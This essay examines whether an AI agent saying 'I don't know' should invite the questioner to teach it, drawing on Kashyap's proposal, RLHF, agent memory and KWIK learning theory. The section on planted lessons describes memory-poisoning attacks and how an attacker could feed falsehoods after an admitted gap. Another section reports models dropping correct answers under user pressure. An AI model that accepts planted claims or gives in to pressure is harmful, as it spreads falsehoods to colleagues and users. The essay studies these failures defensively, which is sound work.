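# Should an AI agent treat "I don't know" as a request for teaching?

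## What does it mean to treat "I don't know" as a request for teaching?

An AI agent is a program that carries out tasks for people. Today's agents are usually built on a language model, a system that has learned to produce text from large amounts of existing text. Agents regularly get questions they cannot answer. One proposal is that the agent should then say "I don't know" and treat this as a request for the person who asked to teach it.

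Suppose a company runs such an agent in its office chat. An employee asks which form a new supplier in Norway has to fill in before the company can pay its first invoice, and the agent has no information about this. It can guess by naming a form that similar companies often use. It can abstain, which means declining to answer. It can search the company's files or the web. Or it can ask the employee to teach it, by saying that it does not know, asking which form is right, and keeping the reply for the next foreign supplier.

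In practice the four overlap. *Know Your Limits* (2024), a survey of abstention in language models, defines abstention as the refusal to answer a query, but it also includes partial abstention, where a model says it cannot answer and then offers a guess. Agents that act as well as talk need a stricter standard. Under the criteria in *AgentAbstain* (2026), an agent whose essential tool has failed should report the failure and say that it cannot finish the job. An agent that invents the missing information has not abstained. If two company documents disagree about the form, the agent should tell the employee and hold off on any disputed action. These are sound responses, but the agent learns nothing from them, so it will decline again if asked the same thing next week.

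### Kashyap's argument

The proposal to turn the admission into a lesson comes from Ravi Kashyap, a finance academic, who made it in nearly the same words in two papers. Kashyap (2017), in *Imitation in the Imitation Game*, applied it to trading programs, and Kashyap (2021), in *Artificial Intelligence*, to AI agents in general. As premises, it runs like this:

1. People have accumulated less knowledge than remains for them to gather. (The illustration is the private library of the novelist Umberto Eco, where the stock of unread books kept growing.)
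2. "I don't know" is therefore a correct answer in most situations, and it is also "an invitation to the person asking the question to teach the agent".
3. A questioner who finds that answer unsatisfactory acquires a responsibility to teach the agent a better one. If the agent fails to become intelligent, the fault lies with the teacher, who has not found a method that suits it.
4. The agent must believe that it can learn, and must have the confidence to request lessons on whatever it cannot answer satisfactorily.

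Kashyap writes that adding confidence to "I don't know" produces a better answer, "let me try". He already allows the agent to guess as a starting point, and he expects first attempts to be wrong and later ones to improve through correction. The office agent could therefore say that it doesn't know, name the form it thinks is most likely, and let the employee correct it. She may well find that easier than answering an open question. But the agent has to admit that it doesn't know before it guesses, because otherwise the employee has no reason to suspect that the guess needs correcting.

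He offers a principle, and neither paper reports an experiment. In the general paper, he anticipates objections to the "apparent lack of empirical tests" and replies that evolution has been running the test for millions of years. This is hard to accept as evidence. Evolution has produced animals that learn from one another, but it has never tested an agent that asks the questioner against one that guesses, declines or looks the answer up.

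Nor is there a rule for when to ask. Kashyap closes with a road-map of seven steps, each of which he regards as a separate testable hypothesis. One of them instils in the agent the belief that it is intelligent, and none tells it which gaps deserve a question. The nearest thing to a formal account of curiosity is the Bass model, which he borrows from marketing, where it describes how a new product spreads among buyers. In the finance paper it reads

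f(t) / (1 − F(t)) = p + q·F(t)

Here F(t) is the share of eventual buyers who have adopted the product by time t, f(t) is the rate at which new ones adopt it, and p and q are constants for innovation and imitation. Kashyap treats each new adopter as a piece of information that the agent has collected, so the pace of collection depends on p, q, and how much the agent already has. The equation has no term for the question just asked, who asked it, or the value of an answer, so it doesn't help the office agent decide whether to bother the employee.

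The move from the first premise to the second has a deeper problem. The first premise is about what humanity has yet to find out, but the employee can teach only what they already know. The size of the unknown is a fair reason to say "I don't know" often, but it is no reason to think that the questioner can help, and if anything it makes that less likely.

The inference looks more natural in the settings Kashyap has in mind. He describes questions and answers as the primary way to assess intelligence, and an examiner normally knows the answer. In the finance paper, a better trader teaches the program why its suggestions need revision. The office employee, by contrast, asked because she did not know the answer. Kashyap also wavers about who should teach. In the general paper he calls for "the best teachers that humanity has produced" but later proposes to "make everyone its teacher" instead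 of looking for the right ones.

Even if the questioner has the answer, asking her may not be worth the trouble, since she wants an invoice paid and searching the accounts folder might take seconds. The agent also may not keep the lesson. Kashyap requires that lessons "be reflected in the knowledge store of the agent", but stating this requirement does not meet it. His road-map may even work against it, because its knowledge store retains most completely what the agent has received many times and condenses the rest, while a passing questioner typically gives a lesson only once.

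### Facts, methods and wishes

"I don't know" can mean that the agent lacks a fact, such as which form Norwegian suppliers fill in. It can also mean that the agent lacks a method, such as how the accounts department works out the right form from any supplier's country and the kind of goods it sells. Or the agent may not know what the user wants, such as whether to give them the blank form or send it to the supplier.

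*How Should Agents Ask Questions For Situated Learning?* (2021) analysed recorded dialogues from a task full of uncertainty and found that people asked many "what", "where" and "how" questions about the features and locations of objects, about goals, and about procedures. *Teaching Machines to Converse* (2020), which studies a dialogue agent that answers from a database of facts, divides questions a little differently. A student may ask the teacher to clarify a question they don't understand, ask which of the known facts matter when they don't know where to start, or ask for information they lack and write it down for future use. The paper also criticises dialogue agents of the time for mostly making a poor guess or sending the user to a search engine.

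*Unpacking Human Teachers' Intentions For Natural Interactive Task Learning* (2021) offers some evidence for treating "I don't know" as a request for teaching, and suggests that the request works better when it names the gap. Researchers watched ten people teach a robotic agent about simple objects. When one participant told it to move a green cylinder immediately to the left of a green cube, it replied, "I don't know left of." The participant, who had only made a request until then, responded with a lesson, saying that the green cone was left of the green cube and pointing to each object as it was named. On another occasion, the agent met a question outside its stock of responses and merely repeated "I cannot do that", which didn't show the teacher what it was missing. The researchers concluded that a robot should help the teacher identify the missing concept. The study was small, though,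 and its participants had come to teach and certainly knew what "left of" means.

A request for teaching also differs from a clarifying question, in which the agent asks what the user wants so that it can finish the current task. If the agent asks, "Do you want the blank form, or should I send it to the supplier?", nobody needs the answer again once the form has gone out. In a request for teaching, the agent wants an answer or a method that it intends to keep and reuse. The subject matter alone does not determine which kind of question it is, since an agent may need a fact such as an invoice number only once, while a user's preference can be well worth keeping. Anthropic's *What Claude Tag remembers*, a help page for an assistant that works in a company's chat channels, gives the example of a user telling the assistant to remember, for one channel, that reports go out as tables. The page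 also advises users who correct an entry to have the assistant record the fix so that it applies from then on.

Some systems do not allow for this kind of teaching. The question-answering system in *PassiveQA* (2026) refuses to answer when its knowledge store has nothing on the topic, or when the user could not supply the missing information by clarifying the question. Its fallback message suggests that the user consult "a specialised source", whereas Kashyap thinks teaching should begin when a topic is absent.

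### How a language model learns

Whether an agent can be taught depends on how it acquired its knowledge. A language model is a large network whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers, called weights. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* divides development into preparing data, pre-training and post-training, with further improvement after release. In pre-training, the model processes a very large amount of text and learns to predict the next token, which is a word or piece of a word. It gains most of its knowledge this way but still responds poorly to users. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) shows a model fresh from pre-training the opening of a sentence about who was president of the United States in 2006. The model completes it with George W. Bush, then continues with text about the governor of Florida, a law on internet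 gambling and the calendar for 2009. A post-trained model names Bush, gives the dates of his two terms, and stops.

Post-training usually begins with instruction tuning, in which the model imitates good examples of questions and answers. The model then learns from human feedback, which in the broad sense includes any training on people's comparisons, ratings, corrections or reactions to a model's output. The best-known form, reinforcement learning from human feedback, relies mainly on comparisons, in which people choose the better of two replies to the same prompt. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) explains that pairs are preferred because people score single replies inconsistently.

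Developers then train a second model, the reward model, to predict these choices. It gives each reply a score r, and in the usual formulation, the Bradley–Terry model, the probability that a person prefers reply A to reply B is

1 / (1 + e^(r(B) − r(A)))

If the scores are equal, the probability is one half, and it approaches one as A's score rises further above B's. Training adjusts the reward model until its scores fit the choices people made. The language model then writes replies to many prompts, the reward model scores them, and a learning algorithm changes the language model's weights to make high-scoring replies more likely. This lets a limited number of human judgements guide a lot of training, though Lambert warns that the score is at best a proxy for what people want, and that a model can be trained too far toward raising the score.

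The method is now one of several parts of post-training. Another part rewards the model for answers that a program can check, such as answers to math problems. But people still supply preferences. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 lists "preference selection" among the jobs of paid crowd workers.

This is teaching, but not the kind Kashyap describes. The developer chooses the prompts and hires the judges, and the model makes no requests. A comparison also carries little information. If both replies name the wrong supplier form, the judge can only pick the better-written reply and can't name the right form. Kashyap's proposal is closer to active learning, the branch of machine learning in which the learner chooses which examples a person should label with the correct answer. Each such request is called a query. In the standard arrangement, however, the learner picks from a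 pool of examples and a designated teacher is available to label them. The office agent has to work with whatever questions come up and whoever is available to answer them.

### Where the reply can go

Once the employee has named the right form, the reply can end up in the model's working memory, its external memory or its weights. *AI Meets Brain* (2025), a survey of memory in people and machines, distinguishes these three kinds of memory.

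Working memory is the current conversation. The model reads the employee's reply as part of its context window, the text it can take in at one time, and can use the reply immediately. This requires no training and changes nothing permanently. For example, a new session of Anthropic's programming agent "begins with a fresh context window", according to Anthropic's *How Claude remembers your project*.

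To use a lesson in later conversations, the agent needs persistent memory, which is stored text it can consult without any change to its weights. At the start of each session, the programming agent loads users' instruction files and the notes it has made from their corrections. It treats both as context and may not always follow them. The assistant for chat channels shares what it saves in public channels across the whole workspace, so it could use the employee's answer about Norway to help other colleagues, but it could also pass on a wrong answer.

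Changing the weights is the most thorough way to store a lesson and the hardest to supervise. *Learning to Remember* (2026), another survey, notes that such changes can persist across sessions but are often less transparent and harder to edit safely than stored text. *Route to Remember* (2026) trained facts about users into a model's weights. The model did well on recent material but forgot facts as they aged. It also could not tell when a fact had never been recorded, which is a problem for an agent that is supposed to notice what it does not know.

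A conversation with a user does not normally change the model's weights, though it can do so later if the developer adds it to the data for a future round of training. OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* states that the company may use chats from personal accounts to improve its models when the user's settings allow it, but by default does not train on content from business workspaces. Under terms like these, any lesson an office assistant keeps after the conversation is stored as text.

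## Can the person who asked teach the answer?

The office employee could not teach the agent about the Norwegian form, because she had asked in order to find out. Most people who ask a factual question don't know the answer either, and this is the most serious objection to Kashyap's proposal.

Examiners are an exception, and so are developers who test an agent before release, but an office agent will get few questions from either.

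Instructions are a more useful exception. Suppose the employee writes, "Pay the Norwegian invoice the usual way." To do the job, the agent needs several facts that she probably knows: which invoice she means, whether she wants to see the payment before it goes out, what her team's usual way is, and perhaps the house rule that large payments need a second signature. A model is unlikely to have learned these in pre-training, because they concern one person or one office. Kashyap's premise is therefore much safer when someone has told the agent to do something than when someone has asked it a question. Even then, she knows her own wishes better than the house rules, which she may half remember or know only in last year's version.

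The person who asked can sometimes help find the answer even without knowing it. The employee may recognise the right form when she sees it, or remember that the accounts team sent back the one a Danish supplier used. She may also get the answer from a colleague by Thursday. The agent could invite her to report back, but this only works if she remembers.

The best reply to the objection is that the agent can ask someone else. Kashyap can be read as supporting this. He wants everyone to be a teacher because he believes everyone has something to teach everyone else. He also calls for the best teachers, and the two ideas fit together if the agent matches the teacher to the question. The best teacher on Norwegian supplier forms is probably a clerk in accounts, who may be no help with travel bookings. But then the agent needs some idea of who knows what, and its "I don't know" is no longer an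 invitation to the person who asked.

### An agent that asked strangers

The largest trial of an agent that asks people for knowledge, among those discussed here, did not involve questioners at all. Krishna, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Socially situated artificial intelligence enables learning from human interaction*, put an agent on the photo-sharing network Instagram to improve a vision model, a program that answers questions about pictures. The agent took newly posted photographs at random, wrote a question about each one, and posted it as a comment. It learned to prefer questions with a high score on

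α × (chance of an informative reply) + (1 − α) × (the vision model's uncertainty)

where α is a number between 0 and 1 that sets the balance. The uncertainty term is ordinary active learning. While the vision model can't recognise deer, questions about deer score well, and once people have named enough of them the agent moves on. The reply term comes from another model, which the agent kept training on its own history. A question that had brought in new information counted as a success and any other question as a failure.

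The agent also had to find questions worth scoring among all possible strings of words. The researchers first trained a model to represent the questions people ask as points in a compact space. The agent chose points in that space, and a decoder turned them into sentences. A comparison agent that could use any words began asking incoherent questions, and the researchers stopped it when only 6% of its questions got an answer.

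Over eight months, the main agent asked 236,000 questions and received about 70,000 replies. The share of questions that drew an informative reply rose from 22% to 33%. The vision model's accuracy rose from 18.13% to 39.44% on a separate test of 50,104 items that the researchers collected from paid annotators. The same number of labels from existing datasets raised accuracy only from 11.24% to 17.45%.

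Both terms mattered. An agent that used only the uncertainty term asked long, hard questions, such as whether some tools were made for left-handed people. It got about 30,000 replies to 274,893 questions, and its accuracy levelled off at 31.4%. An agent that used only the reply term got the most replies, but it kept asking about colours and the time of day, and its vision model did not improve.

The main agent learned to ask more about materials and colours and less about why people were doing things. *Is This a Deer I See?* (2022), an article from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, shows how rewording a question can help. "What type of animal is that?" may get a joke or no answer, while "Is that a dog I see?" is more likely to get "No, that's a deer." This is close to Kashyap's "let me try", where the agent offers a guess for someone to correct.

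The experiment supports asking people, but only weakly supports asking the person who asked the question. The people in it had not asked the agent anything. The agent chose them because they had posted a picture, and someone who photographed a deer can usually say that it was a deer. Even so, two-thirds of the agent's questions got no informative reply at the end of the experiment. Wording explains little of that, since questions that human editors had improved got informative replies only 37% of the time.

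The study is now dated. It appeared in September 2022, before chat assistants built on language models were widely used, and it began with a vision model that answered fewer than one in five test questions correctly. It also retrained that model on the replies, whereas an office agent today starts with broad general knowledge and would store a lesson as text. Krishna told Stanford HAI that he wanted to move on to robots that people could correct on the spot. Researchers working on assistants with persistent memory have since had to deal with whether to believe the teacher, a problem that hardly arises when a stranger identifies a deer.

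### Wrong corrections

An agent that has just admitted it doesn't know the answer is poorly equipped to check one that the user offers. Language models are also known to be sycophantic, meaning they tend to agree with a user at the expense of accuracy.

In November 2026 UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education and science, and University College London published a test of this on climate science. According to the UN's own news story, carried by Global Issues as *AI gets climate science right* (2026), the researchers took answers that 15 models had got right and challenged them, first with plain disagreement, then with a claim to be an expert, and then with made-up evidence. Every model abandoned correct answers. Roughly eight in ten of the answers that changed did so when the user first disagreed, before offering any reason. Some models endorsed the claim that carbon dioxide is not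 the main driver of climate change. Heath's *AI models are easy to pressure into giving false climate information* (2026) reports that accuracy fell by 31 to 35 percentage points, and Das's *AI models abandon climate facts at the first sign of user push-back* (2026) specifies that this was under sustained pressure.

Models probably differ a lot, but the UNESCO report gives no figures for individual models in this experiment, as Illingworth (2026) points out in *I Told ChatGPT I Was a Scientist*. He tried three false climate claims and the same three kinds of pressure on ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, in 27 conversations. None of the three changed its answer at the first objection. Claude and Gemini kept saying that the claim was false, while the free version of ChatGPT stopped saying so in five of its nine conversations, four of them after he claimed to be a climate scientist. The test was small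 and informal, but it's a reason not to assume that every current assistant gives in at the first objection.

Training may be part of the cause. Lujain Ibrahim, Franziska Sofia Hafner and Luc Rocher retrained five models to sound warmer, and the warm versions made more factual errors and agreed more often with users' false beliefs, according to the University of Oxford's *Friendly AI chatbots make more mistakes* (2026). Fortune (2026) describes a study of 11 leading systems in which people trusted and preferred AI that justified their convictions. If the people who compare replies for training share this preference, the reward model will learn it, and training will push the language model toward agreement. Users' everyday reactions can also mislead, since people sometimes thank an agent for a wrong answer or say nothing.

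A model that never changed its mind would get a perfect score on the UNESCO test, but nobody could teach it anything. A teachable agent has to accept true corrections from people who sound just like those who are mistaken. A claim of expertise is weak evidence because anyone can make it. The office agent would do better to ask the employee where she found the form, save that source with her answer, and check the answer against the accounts folder.

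### Planted lessons

Some teachers mean harm, or pass on the words of someone who does. Kashyap recommends teamwork, which he expects to raise intelligence "as long as no one is looking to sabotage the efforts of others". *CAPTURE* (Hossain, Shayoni and Morol, 2026) studies what happens when someone tries to sabotage an assistant with persistent memory.

In their example, an agent has recorded that a user likes detailed technical explanations. In the sixth week, a sentence appears in its context saying that the user now wants short summaries without code. The same sentence could appear because the user has moved into management, wants brevity only in morning meetings, or is being sarcastic after a long answer, or because an attacker hid it in a document that the agent retrieved.

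Simple rules rely on two cues: how long ago something last confirmed the old belief, and which channel the new claim came through. Hossain and colleagues prove a limit on every rule that uses only these cues:

(rate of accepting planted claims) + (rate of rejecting genuine ones) ≥ 1 − δ

Here δ measures how different planted claims look from genuine ones on those two cues when the attacker imitates genuine claims as closely as possible. It ranges from 0, when the imitation is perfect, to 1, when planted and genuine claims never look alike. If δ is 0, the two error rates add up to at least 1, so the agent can't get a lower total than it would by accepting every claim or tossing a coin.

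Their system, also named CAPTURE, uses the whole interaction history. For each new claim, it can keep the old belief, add a new one, restrict the old one to a particular setting, replace it, set the claim aside until something corroborates it, or ask the user. It asks when it is too unsure which action is right, within a limit of about one question in twelve interactions.

Asking differs from the other options because it brings in new information. The reply may be wrong, though, and the researchers give a condition for when asking still pays:

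cost of asking + error rate of the reply < error rate without asking

The penalty for asking has to be in the same units as the errors, so a penalty of 0.05 means one question is as bad as a twentieth of a mistake. Suppose the agent would be wrong 20% of the time if it decided alone. If replies are wrong 10% of the time, the total for asking is 0.15, which is less than 0.20, so the agent should ask. If replies are wrong 18% of the time, the total is 0.23, and the agent should not ask.

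The researchers compared the system with simpler ways of handling memory on 480 simulated episodes.

| How the agent treats new claims | Genuine changes it followed | Planted claims that succeeded | Planted claims that succeeded when the attacker adapted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favours the most recent | 85.7% | 51.6% | no test |
| Trusts only the user's channel | 74.1% | 20.0% | 22.1% |
| CAPTURE | 83.5% | 11.5% | 24.7% |

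Trusting the user's channel fails badly when the user pastes in a passage that an attacker wrote. Claims in such passages succeeded 43.6% of the time against the channel rule and 17.5% against CAPTURE. An adaptive attacker had the system's released weights and searched through rewordings of each claim. Against that attacker, CAPTURE was no safer than the channel rule, though it still followed more of the genuine changes.

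The clarifying questions account for 3.6 percentage points of the genuine changes the system followed. It is less clear how well they work when replies are unreliable. The researchers replayed the histories of 40 real users and answered the system's questions from stored annotations, and those answers contained no errors. The case for asking someone who may be wrong therefore rests more on the inequality than on the experiments with people.

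The inequality also covers preferences better than facts. If the office agent asks the employee, "Do you really want short summaries from now on?", she can settle the matter because she is the authority on it. But if she has pasted in a supplier's email that names the wrong form, and the agent asks her to confirm it, she may well say yes in good faith. The agent can learn from a confirming question that she never meant to tell it something, but not that she is sincerely mistaken. Asking her again won't help much, though someone in accounts could catch the error.

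Kashyap's choice of teacher also exposes the agent to deliberate falsehoods. Stanford HAI contrasts the Instagram agent with Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that soon began posting antisocial messages it had learned from people on Twitter. Users could not coordinate an attack on the Instagram agent in the same way because it decided whom to approach. An agent that asks its questioners to teach it lacks that protection. Anyone who wants to plant a falsehood can ask a question the agent probably can't answer, wait for "I don't know", and supply the false answer. If the agent shares its memory across a company, the falsehood reaches colleagues who weren't in the conversation.

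### Is there a duty to teach?

It's hard to see why a dissatisfied questioner would have the responsibility Kashyap assigns them. The employee came for help and promised nothing in return. If her employer expects staff to write down what they find out so that colleagues can use it, she owes them a note about the Norwegian form, but she would owe it even if the office had no agent.

The duty would also require users to teach for free, even though developers pay crowd workers for judgements that can be worth less to the developers than a lesson. Each request interrupts someone, too. Krishna and colleagues cite earlier research in which people did not want to supply labels on demand, and they designed their agent around that reluctance. They had it treat silence as a sign that it had asked the wrong question, which seems sounder than treating silence as the user's failure of duty.

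Consent matters more when a reply becomes training data. The Instagram study had approval from Stanford's ethics board. The researchers introduced every question with "We are a computer science research project". After 48 hours they sent each person a private message, whether or not the person had replied, explaining that answers would help an AI agent recognise things in images and offering to leave theirs out. They contacted only people whose posts were public, and they withheld the photographs because these might contain private information.

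Still, people learned what their answers were for only after giving them, and they had to object to be left out. The researchers found no significant difference in response rates when the agent identified itself as an AI, so disclosing that, at least, seems to lose few replies. An office agent could easily add one sentence at the start saying whether it will save the answer, who will see it, and whether it may be used for training.

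Stored text makes it easier to honour a change of mind. In the reference version of CAPTURE, users can see, revise and delete everything recorded about them. The system keeps the records locally, does not share them between users, and does not store guesses about protected attributes. Keeping records private suits a personal preference, but the answer about Norway is useful because colleagues can see it. Consent to either private or shared storage shouldn't count as consent to the other. If the employee's explanation includes the supplier's bank details, she also can't consent on the supplier's behalf.

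But people may gain something by teaching. Kashyap even says that the best way to learn is to teach. Education researchers describe a protégé effect, in which students work harder to learn material when someone else will benefit. In *Natural Language Communication with a Conversational Teachable Agent*, Love, Law and colleagues (2022) tested two ways of teaching a virtual agent about rocks. Each of the 46 adults taught one agent by clicking on sentences in short articles and another by typing, with encouragement to use their own words. They had up to 20 minutes with each agent, in random order, and took a test before and after.

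Scores rose by an average of 6.39 points with clicking and 5.90 with typing, but the difference was not statistically significant. Typing was slower, so people made fewer attempts to teach, 12.4 on average against 19.2 with clicking. They gained more per attempt by typing (0.543 points against 0.357), a statistically significant difference. Among those who typed, people who reworded the articles more also tended to do better on questions about specific rocks. Participants found typing more useful for their own learning but enjoyed it slightly less.

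These results don't establish that teaching an agent beats studying alone, because no participant read the articles without also teaching. The tests also measured only short-term recall. For a busy person, the gain per minute matters more than the gain per attempt, and the two methods tested produced about the same gain over a fixed session.

The participants also had the answers available. They read about each rock and then explained it, and the reading and rewording may account for much of what they learned. An employee who already knows the right form gains little by typing its name. One who doesn't know it could look it up to teach the agent, and might remember it better afterwards, but the agent could have searched the same folder itself.

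## What can be proved about a learner that asks whenever it is unsure?

Suppose the office agent does have a good teacher, such as a clerk in accounts who knows every supplier form and always replies. Learning theory, the mathematical study of how learners improve with data, can then put limits on how many questions the agent has to ask and how many errors it makes. The closest formal version of Kashyap's proposal is the KWIK framework, named after the paper that introduced it nine years before the proposal, *Knows What It Knows* (Li, Littman and Walsh, 2008). A KWIK learner must either answer accurately or say "I don't know", and it sees the correct answer only when it says "I don't know".

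### One round of KWIK learning

The learner starts with a set of hypotheses, H. Each hypothesis is a complete rule for turning inputs into outputs, and one of them is the true rule. The learner also starts with two tolerances. The error tolerance, ε, is how far an answer may be from the truth and still count as accurate. The failure tolerance, δ, is the highest acceptable probability that the whole run fails. A round then goes like this:

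1. An input arrives. The theory assumes the worst case, in which an adversary picks the inputs.
2. The learner gives an answer or says "I don't know".
3. If it gave an answer, that answer must be within ε of the truth, and a single answer outside this range makes the whole run a failure. The learner sees no label.
4. If it said "I don't know", it sees the label and can use it in every later round.

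One more condition prevents the learner from replying "I don't know" forever. The total number of these replies must not exceed a bound, B(ε, δ), however long the run lasts. Ideally, this bound grows no faster than a polynomial in 1/ε, 1/δ and the size of the problem.

KWIK is stricter than what Kashyap has in mind, since it allows no wrong answers and he expects first attempts to be wrong. It also leaves out the case where the questioner doesn't know the answer, because the label comes from "the environment".

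In the uses that Li and colleagues care about most, the teacher isn't a person. In one example, an agent has to find which of three routes across a small map has the lowest cost. Each stretch of road has three known features, and its cost is a weighted sum of them, but the agent doesn't know the weights. It tries the middle route and finds that the cost is 13. If it guesses that the three weights are equal, which fits everything it has seen, it will estimate 14 for each of the other routes and take the middle one forever. The top route's cost is actually 12, but the agent never finds this out because it never takes that route.

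A KWIK learner works out which costs follow from the ones it has observed. It can calculate that the bottom route costs 14, whatever the weights are. The top route includes a stretch whose features are not a combination of those it has seen, so the learner doesn't know that stretch's cost and takes the route to find out. With d features instead of three, it takes a route that costs more than necessary at most d times.

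### Answering only when all the hypotheses agree

The simplest KWIK algorithm memorises the label for each input. It outputs "I don't know" the first time it sees an input and repeats the label it was given whenever that input comes back. An office agent that worked this way would ask about every supplier once, and what it learned about one Norwegian supplier would not help it with another.

A better algorithm, enumeration, keeps every hypothesis that is consistent with the labels so far. If all the remaining hypotheses predict the same output for a new input, the algorithm gives that output. Otherwise, it outputs "I don't know", receives the label, and discards every hypothesis that got it wrong. The true rule is never discarded, so when all the remaining hypotheses agree, they must be right. Each "I don't know" removes at least one hypothesis, so the algorithm can output it at most |H|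 − 1 times, where |H| is the number of hypotheses at the start.

Li and colleagues illustrate this with a bar where a fight breaks out whenever one patron, the troublemaker, is there and another, the peacemaker, is not. The owner wants to predict fights without knowing who either of them is. Suppose there are three patrons, Ann, Bob and Cal, which makes six hypotheses about who has which role. On the first night only Ann and Bob come. The hypotheses disagree, so the algorithm says "I don't know", and a fight breaks out. Cal must therefore be the peacemaker. On the second night all three come, and the two remaining hypotheses both predict peace, so the algorithm can answer even though it still can't tell whether Ann or Bob is the troublemaker. If Ann later comes alone, it has to say "I don't know" again, and whether there is a fight that night shows which of them it is.

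With 20 patrons, a learner using enumeration says "I don't know" at most 379 times. One that memorises could say it once for each of the 1,048,576 possible groups. The enumeration learner asks less often because it asks only when its remaining uncertainty affects the answer to the current question. This rule is also sensible for the office agent. If it can't tell whether a supplier is Norwegian or Danish, but both countries use the same form, it has no reason to ask.

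Balsubramani (2015), in *The Utility of Abstaining in Binary Classification*, describes each abstention in this algorithm as "a couched label request" and notes that active learning researchers independently developed the same procedure. So at least in this setting, saying "I don't know" is a request for teaching.

The guarantee depends heavily on the label being right. KWIK can cope with random noise, at a price. To estimate how often a biased coin lands heads, a learner that sees only single tosses has to say "I don't know" about

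(1 / 2ε²) × ln(2/δ)

times. To get within 0.1 of the true rate with 95% confidence, that is 185 tosses, and to get within 0.05 it is 738. Averaging works here because the noise has no direction. A clerk who has last year's form in mind will give the same wrong answer every time, and enumeration has no protection against that. One wrong label discards the true rule for good. The surviving hypotheses may then agree on something false, and the learner will state it with complete confidence.

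### The price of never being wrong

Suppose exactly one of the 2^n codes of n binary digits is special, and a learner has to say whether each code it is shown is the special one. A learner that may make mistakes can say "no" every time until it is wrong once, and then it knows the special code. A KWIK learner may not make mistakes, and it can't rule out any new code until it has found the special one, so it may have to say "I don't know" 2^n − 1 times. With 20 digits, it may have to request 1,048,575 labels to avoid one mistake.

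This example comes from *Trading off Mistakes and Don't-Know Predictions*, by Sayedi, Zadimoghaddam and Blum, which notes that the same thing happens with many other simple kinds of rule. The reverse never happens, because anyone can turn a KWIK learner into a guesser by having it guess wherever it would have said "I don't know". It then makes at most as many mistakes as it would have made requests. Requiring absolute certainty therefore makes sense only if a mistake is vastly worse than a question.

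Sayedi and colleagues looked at what happens if the learner may make a few mistakes. They proved that with up to k mistakes allowed, a learner needs at most

(k + 1) × |H|^(1/(k+1))

abstentions. For one million hypotheses, this gives:

| Mistakes allowed | Most abstentions needed |
|---|---|
| 0 | about 1,000,000 |
| 1 | 2,000 |
| 2 | 300 |
| 5 | 60 |

The case of one allowed mistake shows why the number of abstentions falls so fast. The learner again keeps all the hypotheses that fit the labels, but now it compares their predictions. If 1,000 or more are in the minority, it abstains, and the label removes at least 1,000 hypotheses whichever side is wrong. That can happen at most 1,000 times before the million run out. If fewer than 1,000 are in the minority, the learner goes with the majority. If that is its one mistake, only the minority survives, and plain enumeration can sort out those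 hypotheses with fewer than 1,000 further abstentions. The learner therefore abstains at most 2,000 times in total.

The problem is related to a puzzle about finding the highest floor from which an egg can fall without breaking. Someone with one egg has to try every floor in order, while someone with two can skip floors with the first egg and, when it breaks, use the second to test the floors just skipped. Sayedi and colleagues adapted the best solution to this puzzle and lowered the bound from 2,000 to about 1,400. A learner that may make 20 mistakes never has to abstain. It can always predict what the majority of the remaining hypotheses predict, because each mistake removes at least half of them and 20 halvings are more than enough to reduce a million hypotheses to one.

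Most of the reduction in questions comes from allowing the first mistake. If an office can accept one or two wrong forms, its agent can answer when nearly all of its remaining hypotheses agree and ask only when they are divided. This is hard to do in practice because the algorithm has to check every hypothesis, and the number of hypotheses usually grows exponentially with the size of the problem.

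There are much faster methods for some kinds of rule. Suppose a payment needs a second signature if it carries any of certain warning flags, and the agent has a list of 30 flags but doesn't know which ones count. An algorithm from Sayedi and colleagues keeps track of which flags count, which don't, and which are still undecided. If the known flags settle the case, it answers. If they don't and the payment has two or more undecided flags, it guesses that a signature is needed, and if this is wrong, it learns that none of those flags count. If there is exactly one undecided flag, it says "I don't know", because the reply is certain to settle that flag. It makes at most 15 mistakes, and its mistakes and "I don't know" answers together never exceed 30. The standard learner that always answers can make 30 mistakes. So if asking a question is any less harmful than making a mistake, the learner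 that sometimes asks has the better worst case.

*The Extended Littlestone's Dimension for Learning with Mistakes and Abstentions* (Zhang and Chaudhuri, 2016) gives the best possible deterministic strategy for any set of hypotheses. For each of the three possible replies (yes, no and "I don't know"), the learner works out how many further mistakes and abstentions an adversary could force on it, then gives the reply with the lowest number. Computing those numbers can be very hard.

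Zhang and Chaudhuri also studied what happens when none of the hypotheses is exactly right, which Li and colleagues had left as an open problem. Suppose the closest hypothesis is wrong on up to l inputs. Zhang and Chaudhuri showed that for some sets of hypotheses, any learner that abstains only a finite number of times must make at least l mistakes. Office rules have many undocumented exceptions, so an agent learning them can't have KWIK's guarantee of no wrong answers unless it keeps asking indefinitely.

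### When the label comes only after an abstention

The learner in Sayedi and colleagues' model sees the label in every round, so it learns of its mistakes immediately. An office agent often won't. If it names the wrong form, the payment may bounce three weeks later, and a colleague will fix the problem without telling the agent.

Gangrade, Kag and colleagues (2021), in *Online Selective Classification with Limited Feedback*, studied a learner that receives a label only when it abstains. Abstaining therefore avoids a possible mistake and gives the learner information. Their main example is a small device that can send difficult cases to a large model on a server, so here too the teacher may be a machine.

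They also drop the assumption that the learner will eventually be able to answer everything, so the candidate rules may themselves abstain on some inputs. They compare the learner with the rule that, in hindsight, abstained least while making no mistakes, and count only the learner's abstentions beyond that rule's. An office agent should probably refer contract disputes to a lawyer every time, and by this measure those referrals don't count against it. Some cases of "I don't know" are better left as permanent referrals, whereas Kashyap treats each one as a gap to fill.

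The learner keeps every rule that it has not yet seen make a mistake. When these rules agree, it gives their answer. When they disagree, it abstains with a fixed probability p and otherwise gives one of their answers. If it always answered, it would never see a label and could keep a bad rule forever. With random abstentions, a bad rule can make only about 1/p mistakes, up to a logarithmic factor, before the learner sees a label that rules it out. Over T rounds, the learner makes at most about pT excess abstentions. Raising p therefore leads to fewer mistakes but more questions.

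For any μ the designer picks between 0 and 1, the learner can keep to about T^μ mistakes and T^(1−μ) excess abstentions over T inputs, ignoring factors that depend on the number of rules. Gangrade and colleagues proved that no learner can do better as T grows. Over a million inputs, the designer might choose 1,000 mistakes and 1,000 excess abstentions, or 100 mistakes and 10,000 excess abstentions. Unlike a KWIK learner, this one can never stop asking, because the labels may be noisy and there may be no rule that fits them all.

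The result gives the office agent a reason to ask occasionally even when it has a plausible answer, because it can't rely on anyone to report its errors. Gangrade and colleagues call purely random questioning "somewhat unsatisfying" and expect a learner that considers context to do better.

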